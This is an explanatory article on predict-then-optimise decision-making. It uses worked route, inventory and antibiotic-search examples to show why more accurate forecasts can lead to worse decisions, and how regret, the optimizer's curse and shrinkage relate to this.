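# Predict-then-optimise failures: why decisions based on predictive models underperform, and how to correct for prediction error

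## What happens between a prediction and a decision?

Predict-then-optimise makes decisions in two steps. First, a statistical or machine-learning model predicts something unknown, such as tomorrow's travel times, next month's demand or the potency of a chemical not yet made. Then an optimiser, a program that searches through the possible actions, picks the one that would be best if the predictions were true. The approach belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and logistics. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) describes it as still dominant in many applications. *RL-PaO* (2026) lists uses of the approach that include retail pricing, stock control and the dispatch of power in small local grids.

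Decisions based on a predictive model often turn out worse than predicted, and sometimes worse than decisions based on a less accurate model. The causes and remedies vary from case to case. Telling them apart requires an understanding of the two steps, prediction and optimisation, and a few terms.

### From features to outcome

Each case starts with features, meaning whatever the decision-maker can observe beforehand. Write x for the features and y for the unknown quantity. The model f turns the features into a prediction, ŷ = f(x). The optimiser works with a set of allowed actions and a cost C(a, y) for taking action a when the unknown quantity turns out to be y. It puts the prediction in the place of the true value and returns

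a(ŷ) = the allowed action a with the smallest C(a, ŷ).

The decision-maker chooses the action a(ŷ) based on the prediction ŷ. The resulting loss, C(a(ŷ), y), also depends on the true value y, which becomes known later.

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) gives a simple example, in which a planner solves a delivery routing problem several times a day. The model predicts the travel time for every stretch of road from features such as current traffic, weather, holidays and the time of day. The allowed actions are the routes from the depot to the customer. The optimiser adds up the predicted times along them and returns a route that is the quickest or close to the quickest. The outcome is the time the van actually takes.

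With a stock order the cost is less obvious, because ordering too much and ordering too little both lose money. Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, documents the winning entry in a contest called VN2, which covered 599 combinations of shop and product. Each week the entrants ordered a whole number of units of each product, and the goods went on sale in the third week after the order. A missed sale cost 1.0, and a unit left over at the end of a week cost 0.2. Szabłowski's features were mostly past sales, the time of year and the identity of the shop and product. (Other systems also draw on weather forecasts or the volume of Google searches for a product, two examples that Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, give.)

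Szabłowski's model predicted demand for each of the next three weeks. The ordering rule added the stock on hand and in transit, then subtracted predicted sales for the first two weeks to estimate the stock left when the new order arrived. It then ordered enough to reach a target for the third week, equal to that week's predicted demand plus a safety buffer. A shortage costs five times as much as a leftover, so the textbook rule is to cover demand with a probability of 1.0/(1.0 + 0.2), or about 83%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, this requires a buffer of 0.967 standard deviations. Szabłowski assumed that the standard deviation was a multiple of the square root of the forecast and tuned the multiplier on past weeks. Suppose the forecast is 25 units and the multiplier is 1. The standard deviation is then 5, the buffer just under 5 and the target about 30. With 12 units already expected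 on the shelf, the order is 18. Over the contest, the combination of a carefully built forecast and this fairly simple rule cost 13.2% less than the organisers' benchmark.

Choosing a molecule to synthesise follows the same steps, but there are far too many allowed actions to list. A 2026 review, *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, describes how a platform called SyntheMol designed antibiotics against the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*. The researchers tested three chemical libraries on the bacterium in the lab and sorted the compounds into active and inactive. They then trained three models on these results to predict activity. A search algorithm used the predictions to guide its search through a space of more than 30 billion possible compounds, assembling molecules from about 132,000 building blocks with 13 known chemical reactions. The process produced six structurally new antibiotics.

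People usually intervene before the last step. *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* (2025) reports that a chemist inspected the top-ranked molecules for instability, poor solubility and known causes of toxicity, and that the group synthesised only 11 of them. Models also differ in whether they describe circumstances or the action itself. Traffic and weather are the same whichever route the planner takes, but a molecule's features are part of the action, so each step of the search gives the model a different input, often one that no laboratory has tested.

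### Prediction error and regret

One of the two ways to score such a system is by its prediction error, which compares the predictions with the true values. The usual measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between each prediction and the true value. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones, and it treats a forecast that is 3 too high the same as one that is 3 too low.

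Regret, or decision loss, compares the actions instead. It is the true cost of the chosen action minus the true cost of the best action:

regret = C(a(ŷ), y) − C(a(y), y).

Regret is the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the best allowed action, with both costs calculated using the true value y. The prediction affects regret only through the action it leads to. Regret is never negative, since no allowed action can cost less than the best one. Analysts average it over many cases so that a lucky guess doesn't make a poor system look good.

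Take two routes to the same address.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cost | 10 | 12 |
| Forecast | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Squared error | 1.44 | 1.44 |

Each forecast is off by 1.2, giving a mean squared error of 1.44, which would be respectable for many purposes. But Route 2's forecast of 10.8 is lower than the other route's 11.2, so the optimiser chooses Route 2. The trip costs 12 instead of 10, a regret of 2.

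The trip also exceeds its forecast by 1.2. This gap is disappointment, which differs from regret, since a driver with only one road to choose from can be badly disappointed but have no regret.

Any forecast that was lower for Route 1 than for Route 2 would have given zero regret, however inaccurate it was. Decisions can therefore get worse as accuracy improves. *Data-driven Optimization for Drone Delivery Service Planning with Online Demand* (2024) gives a two-path example in which the more accurate of two models leads to the choice of the worse path.

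### Where the predictions come from

The model learns from training data, a set of past cases in which both the features and the true values are recorded. Its error on those cases understates its error on new ones, because the fitting procedure has already adjusted the model to them. Analysts therefore hold back some cases as test data and measure the error there. Szabłowski started with 157 weeks of sales history and kept the last 18 as a test. Splitting by date matters here because the model has to predict weeks that come after the ones it learned from. In about 10.6% of the weekly observations, the product was out of stock, so the recorded sales of zero don't show how many customers wanted it. Szabłowski treated those weeks as missing.

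A model is misspecified when none of the shapes it can take matches the true relationship. The standard example, also used in Liu's *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), is a straight line fitted to a curved trend. More data will help find the best straight line, but it won't make the line curve. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) deliberately created this problem in a simulated road grid, where the true cost of each road was a fifth-degree polynomial of the features and one of the models they fitted was linear. They point out that there is essentially no hope of driving regret to zero with such a model. In practice nobody knows the true relationship, so it is safest to assume that a simple model is misspecified to some degree.

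The activity predictors in the antibiotic work are surrogate models, which are trained to approximate a slower, more expensive evaluation. A laboratory test takes days and uses up materials, whereas a surrogate can score millions of molecules. People may then start to treat the score as the result. *SyntheMol-RL* (2026), which describes a later version of the platform, defines a "hit" as a molecule whose predicted activity and predicted solubility both pass a threshold. By that definition, 11.6% of the molecules from its best generator were hits, against 0.006% of the 21 million that the researchers screened from a ready-made collection. The hit rate is a fair measure of how well the generator searches for high-scoring molecules, but laboratory tests are needed to find out how many of them work as antibiotics.

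Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Shoppers' habits drift, new products replace old ones, and an event like COVID-19 disrupts many patterns at once. To account for such changes, Szabłowski gave each year of historical data half the weight of the following year. A shift doesn't always make decisions worse. Liu describes two routes, one of which already costs more in certain weather. Adding 5 to its cost in that weather makes the data look very different by the usual statistical measures but doesn't change the best choice.

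Finally, a policy is a rule that maps what is known about a case to an action. A forecasting model and an optimiser together make a policy, because they turn features into an action. Szabłowski's policy was one formula that produced 599 orders every week. The term is useful because it also covers rules that contain no forecast, such as "order what sold last week", so a planner can compare them with the elaborate system on equal terms.

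### Why the two steps usually stay apart

Models are often trained without regard to the action they will inform, even if only the action counts in the end. Elmachtoub and Grigas attribute this habit to the difficulty of each task taken alone, but there are also good practical reasons for it. Forecasting and optimisation both have mature, standard tools. Hu and colleagues note that a two-step system can use any off-the-shelf prediction method, including ones that would be hard to train in any other way. The same forecast can also serve several decisions. A shop can use its demand forecast to plan both the staff rota and the stock order, and the people who build the forecast need not know about either.

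People can also read a forecast, which Hu and colleagues regard as crucial because in most applications the system supports a human decision-maker rather than replacing one. A planner who sees a predicted travel time can doubt it, overrule it, or ask what would happen if a bridge closed. Answering that question means rerunning the optimiser, but doesn't require a new model. Szabłowski adds that separating the forecast from the decision makes it easier to tell whether the forecast or the ordering rule needs work.

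The two-step method also takes less computing time than its main alternative, decision-focused learning, which trains the model to lower regret instead of prediction error. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two-step method does not have to solve the optimisation problem again at each round of training, and that it is the better choice wherever its decisions are equally good.

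### What perfect predictions would do

The two-step method assumes that better predictions make better decisions. This is true when predictions are perfect. If ŷ equals y, the optimiser solves the true problem and the regret is zero, as Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) observe in *Decision-Focused Learning*. For imperfect predictions, Liu proves that regret cannot exceed the size of the prediction error multiplied by a number that measures how far apart the allowed actions are, at least when the cost is a plain sum like the length of a route. For the two routes, this bound is 2.4, the sum of the two errors of 1.2, and the actual regret was 2. The bound falls to zero as the errors do, but regret can still rise below it while the error falls.

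A prediction is "perfect" here only if it matches the value that actually occurs. Most models are built to predict an average instead. An average is enough for choosing a route, because the best choice is the route with the lowest average time, but not for a stock order. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the costs are those of the VN2 contest. The exact average is 5. An order of 5 leaves 5 units over half the time and loses 5 sales the other half, for an average cost of 3. An order of 10 costs 1 on average, and someone who knew the demand in advance would pay nothing.

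In a simulation by Bertsimas and Kallus with 5 warehouses and 12 delivery points, decisions based on a single best guess of demand soon stopped improving as the data grew, and their cost stayed above the optimum. Cameron and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large when the true cost is the product of two uncertain quantities that move together, such as travel time and demand, and the model predicts the average of each separately.

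If the predictions gave the realised value of every allowed action, the optimiser could simply choose the best one. Every failure of the two-step method comes from how it uses imperfect predictions, and there are five main causes. A model with a small average error can still be wrong in the cases where the choice depends on it. An optimiser that compares many noisy estimates tends to pick an option whose estimate is too favourable. A wide search can end among candidates unlike anything in the training data, where the model has little basis for its predictions. A model may predict outcomes well from past records but be wrong about what an action would change. Finally, conditions can change after training, sometimes in response to the decisions themselves.

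## Why can a more accurate model lead to a worse decision?

In the two-route example, the true costs were 10 and 12, but Model A forecast 11.2 and 10.8, so the optimiser chose the worse route. Another model, Model B, might forecast 2 and 4.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Sum of squared errors | Chosen route | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cost | 10 | 12 | – | – | – |
| Model A | 11.2 | 10.8 | 2.88 | Route 2 | 2 |
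| Model B | 2 | 4 | 128 | Route 1 | 0 |

The choice of route depends only on the difference between the two costs. Model B underestimates both costs by 8, so it gets the difference exactly right, although its squared error is 44 times that of Model A and it would be useless for telling a customer when to expect the van. Model A is 1.2 too high on the cheaper route and 1.2 too low on the more expensive one, so its estimate of the difference is off by 2.4. The true difference is only 2, so Model A ranks the routes in the wrong order.

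A fitted model can have the same problem. Liu uses an example in which one route always costs 1, while the cost of a second depends on a feature x, such as the weather, that runs from 0 to 8. The second route is cheaper only when x is above about 1. The planner fits a straight line to that route's past costs and chooses it when the line is below 1. The line with the smallest squared error crosses 1 at x = 4, so the planner chooses the wrong route whenever x is between about 1 and 4. Another line has a much lower R² (the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for), but it crosses 1 near x = 1 and leads to nearly the best decisions.

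The least-squares line does badly because it gives every data point equal weight. The variable route is clearly cheaper beyond x = 4, so a better estimate of its cost there improves R² without changing any decision. Liu therefore recommends collecting data between x = 0 and x = 2, where the choice is in doubt. The example depends on the model being misspecified. With enough data, a model that could follow the true shape of the costs would fit well and switch routes in the right place.

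### When an error changes the decision

Many planning problems are linear, meaning that the total cost is the sum of each quantity multiplied by its unit cost. If y is the list of unit costs and a is the list of quantities, the total is y·a. For a route, the quantity is 1 for each road the van uses and 0 for every other road.

With two routes, each possible pair of costs is a point on a plane, with the cost of Route 1 on the horizontal axis and the cost of Route 2 on the vertical axis. The two costs are equal along the diagonal. Route 1 is the better choice above it and Route 2 below it. The true costs (10, 12) lie above the diagonal. Model B's forecast (2, 4) is far from them but also above the diagonal, whereas Model A's forecast (11.2, 10.8) is close to them but below it.

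Problems with more actions have more regions, one for each action that can be the best. Each region is a cone, a wedge that widens outwards from the origin, because doubling every cost doubles the total for every action and leaves the best one unchanged. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) point out in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* that regret is zero whenever the forecast and the true costs lie in the same cone, however far apart they are. A model that overestimates every travel time by half still leads to the quickest route, but one that adds a minute to every road may not, because it adds more time to routes made up of many short roads.

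Zhang and colleagues also measure how far a point is from the edge of its cone. They divide the reduced cost, which is the amount the total cost would rise if the plan moved to a neighbouring action, by the length of that move. At the true costs, switching from Route 1 to Route 2 adds 2. The switch changes two quantities by 1 each, so its length is √2, and the distance to the edge is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Any forecast within 1.41 of the true costs leads to the right route. Model A's forecast is 1.70 away, straight towards the boundary, so it crosses it. Model B's is 11.3 away, but its error is parallel to the boundary and would not cross it however large it was.

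Regret therefore changes in jumps. Suppose a model forecasts the cost of Route 1 correctly, at 10, and its forecast for Route 2 gradually falls from the true value of 12. The squared error grows smoothly. Regret stays at zero until the forecast drops below 10, then jumps to 2 and stays there however low the forecast goes. (These flat stretches and jumps are also what makes it hard to train a model on regret directly.)

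The size of the jump depends on how far apart the true costs are. When they are close, a small error is enough to make the optimiser choose the wrong route, but the regret is also small. If Route 2 really cost 10.1, for example, the regret would be only 0.1.

### How much regret can an error cause?

In a linear problem, regret is at most the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the chosen action and the best one. This is a sharper version of the bound in the previous section, which used the greatest distance between any two allowed actions. The proof that Liu gives comes down to three lines:

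regret = y·a(ŷ) − y·a(y)

= (y − ŷ)·(a(ŷ) − a(y)) + ŷ·(a(ŷ) − a(y))

≤ ‖y − ŷ‖ × ‖a(ŷ) − a(y)‖

The second line adds and subtracts the same amount. Its last term is the difference in predicted cost between the two actions. This term cannot be positive because a(ŷ) has the lowest predicted cost, so the third line drops it. The third line then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under this inequality, multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and summing the results gives at most the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths.

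For Model A, the bound is the error of 1.70 times the distance of 1.41 between the two routes, which gives the same 2.4 as before. For Model B, the two routes are the same, so the distance and the bound are both zero, even though the error is 11.3.

The bound on regret shrinks as the prediction error shrinks. But when two models have errors of similar size, either can have the lower regret, because regret depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size.

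### When is it enough to predict the average?

Knowing the average costs is enough to choose a route, and the same is true of any linear problem with known constraints. For any fixed action a and costs y, averaging y·a gives the same result as averaging y first and then multiplying by a, so the action with the lowest cost under the average y also has the lowest average cost.

Suppose Route 1 always costs 10, while Route 2 costs 8 on half of all days and 16 on the other half, for an average of 12. Route 1 is the better choice, but a driver who always takes it will have a regret of 2 on the days when Route 2 costs 8, or 1 on average. A driver who always takes Route 2 has an average regret of 3. The difference of 2 equals the regret calculated from the average costs of 10 and 12, and Liu gives this as a general result. The remaining regret of 1 comes from not knowing the day's traffic, and only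 information about that particular day, such as a traffic report, can reduce it.

The average stops being enough when the cost is not linear in the unknown quantity, as with a stock order. Suppose that each unit costs 2, each lost sale costs 10, leftovers are worthless and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the shop orders w units, demand exceeds the order with probability (100 − w)/100, and when it does, the average shortfall is (100 − w)/2. The average cost is therefore

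2w + 10 × (100 − w)²/200.

One more unit costs 2 and saves 10 if a customer wants it. It is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is above 2/10, so the shop should order up to the 80th percentile of demand, which is 80. Liu gives the general rule, which is to order the quantity that covers demand with probability (p − c)/p, where c is the unit cost and p is the lost-sale cost.

| Number used as forecast and order | Mean squared error | Cost of stock | Cost of lost sales | Average total cost |
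| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (the mean) | 833 | 100 | 125 | 225 |
| 80 (the 80th percentile) | 1,733 | 160 | 20 | 180 |

A demand forecast of 80 has more than twice the squared error of a forecast of 50, but ordering 80 units costs 20% less than ordering 50. More data wouldn't help a shop that orders the mean, because 50 is the exact mean. The shop needs its model to give it a number other than the mean. Szabłowski used a safety buffer for this purpose in the VN2 contest.

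Liu cites work by Er and Liu, who constructed problems with several products in which no single forecast of demand leads to the best order. In these problems, the planner has to use the whole distribution of demand, meaning the possible values and their probabilities.

Averages are also insufficient when the unknown quantity limits what the planner can do. Suppose a warehouse can dispatch either 80 or 120 parcels tomorrow, with equal probability, depending on how many staff turn up. The average is 100, but a promise to send 100 parcels will fail half the time. The planner has to decide how often a failure is acceptable, or what to do with the parcels that can't be sent, and neither decision can rest on the average alone. Linear programs have a mirror-image version, the dual, in which limits of this kind appear as costs. Liu warns that the average limit is not enough there either, because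 the solution of the dual depends on which limit actually occurs.

Liu's tutorial describes another exception, which arises when the driver in the example above can see the traffic before setting off. The trip then costs 8 on good days and 10 on bad ones, or 9 on average. A courier firm that plans with the average cost of each route would expect to pay 10, so it would turn down a job paying 9.50 and miss an average profit of 0.50, even though both route averages were correct.

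### Costs that combine several predictions

Even when a problem is linear in its costs, the decision can go wrong if each cost is the product of two predictions. Cameron and colleagues give the example of a delivery company choosing a depot site. The cost of serving a customer is the number of deliveries multiplied by the travel time. The company typically predicts demand and travel time with separate models and multiplies the results. But rain can increase both demand and travel time, since people order more and traffic slows down.

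Suppose a company is choosing between two depots, and half of all days are wet. It makes 10 deliveries on a dry day and 30 on a wet day. From the city centre, each delivery takes 10 minutes on a dry day and 30 on a wet day. From the ring road, each takes 22 minutes in any weather. One model correctly predicts an average of 20 deliveries a day, and another correctly predicts that the delivery time from the city centre averages 20 minutes across days. The company multiplies these averages and expects 400 minutes of driving a day from the city centre, compared with 440 from the ring road, so it picks the city centre. It then drives an average of (100 + 900)/2 = 500 minutes a day, because wet days bring both more deliveries and slower ones.

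Multiplying separate averages gives the correct average for the product if the two quantities are independent once the features are known, and adding them always gives the correct average for the sum. The company could also use its records to predict the product directly, as total minutes of driving per day.

Cameron and colleagues proved that the loss can grow without limit by constructing pairs of quantities. In each pair, both quantities are positive on average, but at least one is zero in every case. Their product is therefore always zero, but the product of their averages is positive, so the planner pays to avoid options that are actually free. Each additional pair adds another unnecessary payment.

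They also ran a simulation with 20 customers and 20 possible sites for one depot. At half of the sites, travel times were correlated with demand, and they varied the correlation from −1 to 1 in 11 steps, with ten runs at each step. The two-step method averaged travel time and demand separately over the training data. At zero correlation, it did as well as a planner who used the average of their product. As the correlation rose, it did increasingly badly, because it underestimated the cost of the correlated sites and tended to choose one of them. Negative correlation made it overestimate those costs substantially, but it still tended to choose the right site because the errors, like Model B's, were in a harmless direction.

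The size of the losses this causes in practice is unclear. Cameron and colleagues found published systems for planning bus lines, ride sharing and car-industry supply chains that multiply predictions of this kind together, with no stated allowance for shared causes such as weather or season. They could not measure the losses because none of the underlying data was public.

### Evidence from investment and stock control

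Wang, Loke and Zuo (2026), in *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate*, report that the model that led to the best decisions sometimes had twice the prediction error of the most accurate model. The models predicted trading volumes for a fund manager who divides money among several stocks and pays trading costs, which are lower when a stock's volume is high. These costs are not linear in volume, so a single forecast of average volume is not enough to choose the best allocation. They measured decisions by regret, the percentage by which a method's cost exceeded that of a benchmark with perfect information.

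On simulated data with two stocks, two kinds of neural network had almost the same mean squared error, 23.1 and 23.8. The slightly more accurate one had a regret of 38.9%, compared with 15.0% for the other. The claim about double the error holds on real data for four stocks from 2010 to the start of 2019:

| Model | What the optimiser received | Mean squared error | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
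| Neural network (LSTM) | One number | 0.23 | 0.03% |
| Random forest | One number | 0.44 | 1.89% |
| Random forest | A distribution | 0.44 | 0.02% |
| XGBoost | One number | 1.36 | 327.82% |
| XGBoost | A distribution | 1.36 | 1.94% |

The random forest had about twice the error of the neural network and a lower regret, but only by 0.01 percentage points. The comparison also favoured the random forest, because the optimiser received a distribution from it and only a single number from the neural network. With a single number, the same random forest had a regret of 1.89%. The table is stronger evidence for giving the optimiser a distribution than for tolerating an inaccurate model. XGBoost, the least accurate model, had the highest regret in both formats. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues also found that regret tended to fall as error fell within each machine-learning method.

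The mismatch looks much larger in *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026), which tested 38 forecasting methods on data from a company that supplies spare parts for equipment fleets. Customers order several parts at once, and an order counts as filled only if every part is in stock. The researchers used each method's forecasts to set stock levels and then replayed 20,330 real orders. The correlation between the methods' ranking by accuracy and their ranking by share of orders filled was −0.555, where −1 means opposite rankings and 1 means identical ones. A weighted moving average had the lowest error and filled 56% of orders. Croston's method, a classic technique for items that sell only occasionally, had about four times the error and filled 86%.

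Demand was zero in 70% of the months in this data. A method that forecasts close to zero will be right most of the time but will leave the shelf empty when an order arrives. Croston's method tends to forecast too much in the quiet months, and the excess stock covers the sudden orders.

But the share of orders filled doesn't account for the cost of the excess stock. Croston's method led to almost 50% more inventory than the moving average. Chin and colleagues had also given every method the same safety factor, which sets the size of the buffer. When they chose the cheapest safety factor for each method, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. On retail data with few months of zero demand, the correlation was positive, at 0.36, using a simpler measure of service. The study therefore shows that accuracy is a poor guide to service for rarely ordered parts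 when every method uses the same safety factor, but not that the less accurate methods were better value.

*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) describes a simulation of spare-parts management that includes the cost of stock. The most accurate models, XGBoost and random forest, did not always have the lowest total cost. Croston's method and its variants were less accurate but could be substantially cheaper. The demand was synthetic, so the size of the saving may not carry over to a real warehouse.

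Electricity trading provides an example where the error is in the forecast's uncertainty. In a popular strategy for batteries, the trader buys power in the hour with the lowest forecast price and sells in the hour with the highest, using percentiles of the forecast to set a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) analyses a version in which the trade goes ahead only if the market meets both limits. It shows that, depending on how prices behave, a forecast that exaggerates the uncertainty can earn more than the true distribution, because wider limits allow more trades to go through.

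The battery trader and the spare-parts company both turned forecasts into actions using a fixed rule that was not the best response to an accurate forecast. An error in the forecast can then make up for a fault in the rule. The shop that orders whatever its model predicts also does better when the model predicts 80 than when it predicts the correct average of 50. Fixing the rule is usually wiser than keeping the error, because other people may be using the same forecast for something else.

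Greater accuracy tends to improve decisions when it reduces errors of every kind. Smet (2025), in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, simulated classifiers at chosen levels of accuracy for three problems: scheduling jobs on a machine, choosing items for a knapsack of limited capacity, and finding the shortest path through a real road network. The classifiers predicted a category, such as a job's priority or how congested a road was. In all three problems, average regret fell steadily as the share of correct predictions rose. Mistakes increased regret most where the categories differed most, for example where an urgent job counted for 128 times as much as a minor one. The simulated mistakes were random and spread evenly over the wrong categories, so a more accurate classifier made fewer mistakes of each type. Real models can differ in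 which mistakes they make, so a model that makes fewer mistakes may make ones that do more harm to the decision.

### Can more data make decisions worse?

More data usually makes predictions more accurate, but it can also make decisions worse, because higher accuracy doesn't always mean lower regret. *A Deficiency of the Predict-Then-Optimize Framework* (2023) gives an extreme case. A company can spend 1 to make a product available, and it receives 10,000 if at least one unit sells. Demand is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The company should go ahead, because its expected profit is 4,999.

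The company predicts demand by averaging past observations, and the optimiser treats the prediction as exact. An average of 0.9 is less than one whole unit, so the optimiser calculates zero sales and rejects the product. It accepts the product only if every past observation was a 1. With n observations, the probability of this is (1/2)ⁿ, so the expected profit is 4,999 × (1/2)ⁿ, or about 2,500 with one observation and 5 with ten. As the number of observations grows, the estimate of average demand approaches the correct value of 0.5, but the probability of the wrong decision approaches 1.

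This happens because the reward depends on whether demand reaches a threshold, and average demand is a poor guide to whether it will. This is a more severe form of the stock-ordering problem and has the same remedy, which is for the company to predict the probability of a sale. The paper also considers a linear problem, where the average is the right thing to predict. In its example, the chance of a wrong choice is 50% with one observation, 25% with two and 50% again with three. But the two options differ in value by only five billionths, so a wrong choice loses almost no value, and with unlimited data the decision is optimal.

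More data can also make decisions temporarily worse, even when the method is designed for the decision. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (Besbes and Mouchtaki, 2021) studies a standard approach to stock ordering: order the quantity that would have been cheapest over the past sales periods. It calculates the worst-case regret, which is the extra cost under the least favourable demand distribution, as a percentage of the cost to someone who knows that distribution. If the ideal order covers demand 90% of the time, this regret is 49.3% with 10 observations, 26.8% with 20 and 8.1% with 100. It falls steeply overall, but adding a single observation sometimes increases it.

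The increases are related to rounding. The method must choose one of the past demand figures, and there isn't always one at the 90th percentile. With 9 observations it chooses the largest figure, and with 10 it chooses the second largest. Besbes and Mouchtaki show that the best possible method uses a mixture of two neighbouring figures. It needs 50 observations to guarantee a regret of at most 10%, whereas the standard method needs 71. The difference matters for a shop with weekly sales figures, which collects only about 50 observations a year.

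Finally, old data can mislead if demand has changed. *From Contextual Data to Newsvendor Decisions* (2023) finds that when past and future demand differ, a shop may do better in the worst case by using only some of its observations. For less extreme patterns of demand, the extra loss from using all of them is much smaller.

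## Why do the options that look best tend to disappoint?

When an optimiser compares many noisy estimates, the option it picks tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high. This happens even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

In this section, options have values rather than costs, so higher is better. (With costs, the route with the lowest forecast tends to take longer than forecast.)

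*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's first example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, but the chosen option is worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The regret is zero because the other two options were no better.

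### Proof of the curse

Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. The chosen option has the highest V, and the best option has the highest μ. Then

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

The first step holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, and the second because no option has a higher true value than the best one. The last expression is the error in the estimate of the best option, and which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates. That estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero, and the disappointment on the left must average zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average disappointment is exactly zero only if the decision-maker is certain to choose the best option.

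Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, split disappointment into two parts:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) = [V(chosen) − μ(best)] + [μ(best) − μ(chosen)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the highest true value among the options, and the second is regret. A correction can reduce one without reducing the other.

### How large is the disappointment?

Disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. For options of equal value, Smith and Winkler give these figures, in standard deviations of the estimates:

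| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With 30 options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. The growth is of the order of the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, n. To see why, let M be the highest estimate and t any positive number. Then

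e^(t × average of M) ≤ average of e^(tM) ≤ n × e^(t²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second replaces the largest of n terms with the sum of all n, each of which averages e^(t²/2) for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an upper limit of (ln n)/t + t/2 on the average of M. This limit is smallest when t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). For the 30 billion compounds that SyntheMol could search, it is just under 7 standard deviations. That figure assumes the errors follow bell curves with the same spread, which is doubtful for molecules unlike any in the training data.

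Gaps between the true values reduce the disappointment, because the best option is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. A mistake in their simulation made the published disappointments too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, the original paper, replaced them. (Ben-Haim's notes still show the old figures.)

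| Gap Δ | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the decision-maker chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 with each wrong choice, so regret accounts for at least 0.27 of the 0.54.

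Errors cause less disappointment when the options share them. Take two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and choosing the option with the higher estimate leads to an average disappointment of 0.5. If the errors always go the same way, the average disappointment is zero. If they always go opposite ways, one estimate is always too high and the disappointment is always 1. Smith and Winkler expect errors to go the same way more often than not. For example, rival plans for an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there.

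### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a typical value. It requires a prior, meaning a description of how the true values are spread before anyone looks at the estimates. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ, the shrunk estimate is

w × V + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

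The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight | Shrunk estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 2 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Option B | 3 | 2 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.6 |

Option B has the higher estimate, but after shrinkage Option A is well ahead. B's estimate is probably mostly error, because a true value of 3 would be exceptional under this prior, while errors of 2 or 3 are common for an estimate this noisy.

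If the prior is right, an option's shrunk estimate is the average true value of all options with the same raw estimate and noise level. This also holds for the chosen option, because the choice depends only on the estimates, which the shrunk values already take into account. The average disappointment is therefore zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that choosing the option with the highest shrunk estimate gives, on average, at least as high a true value as choosing the one with the highest raw estimate.

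In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest raw estimate. Shrinking the estimates toward the mean, with more shrinkage for the noisier group, did better still and chose a grounded charity about 90% of the time.

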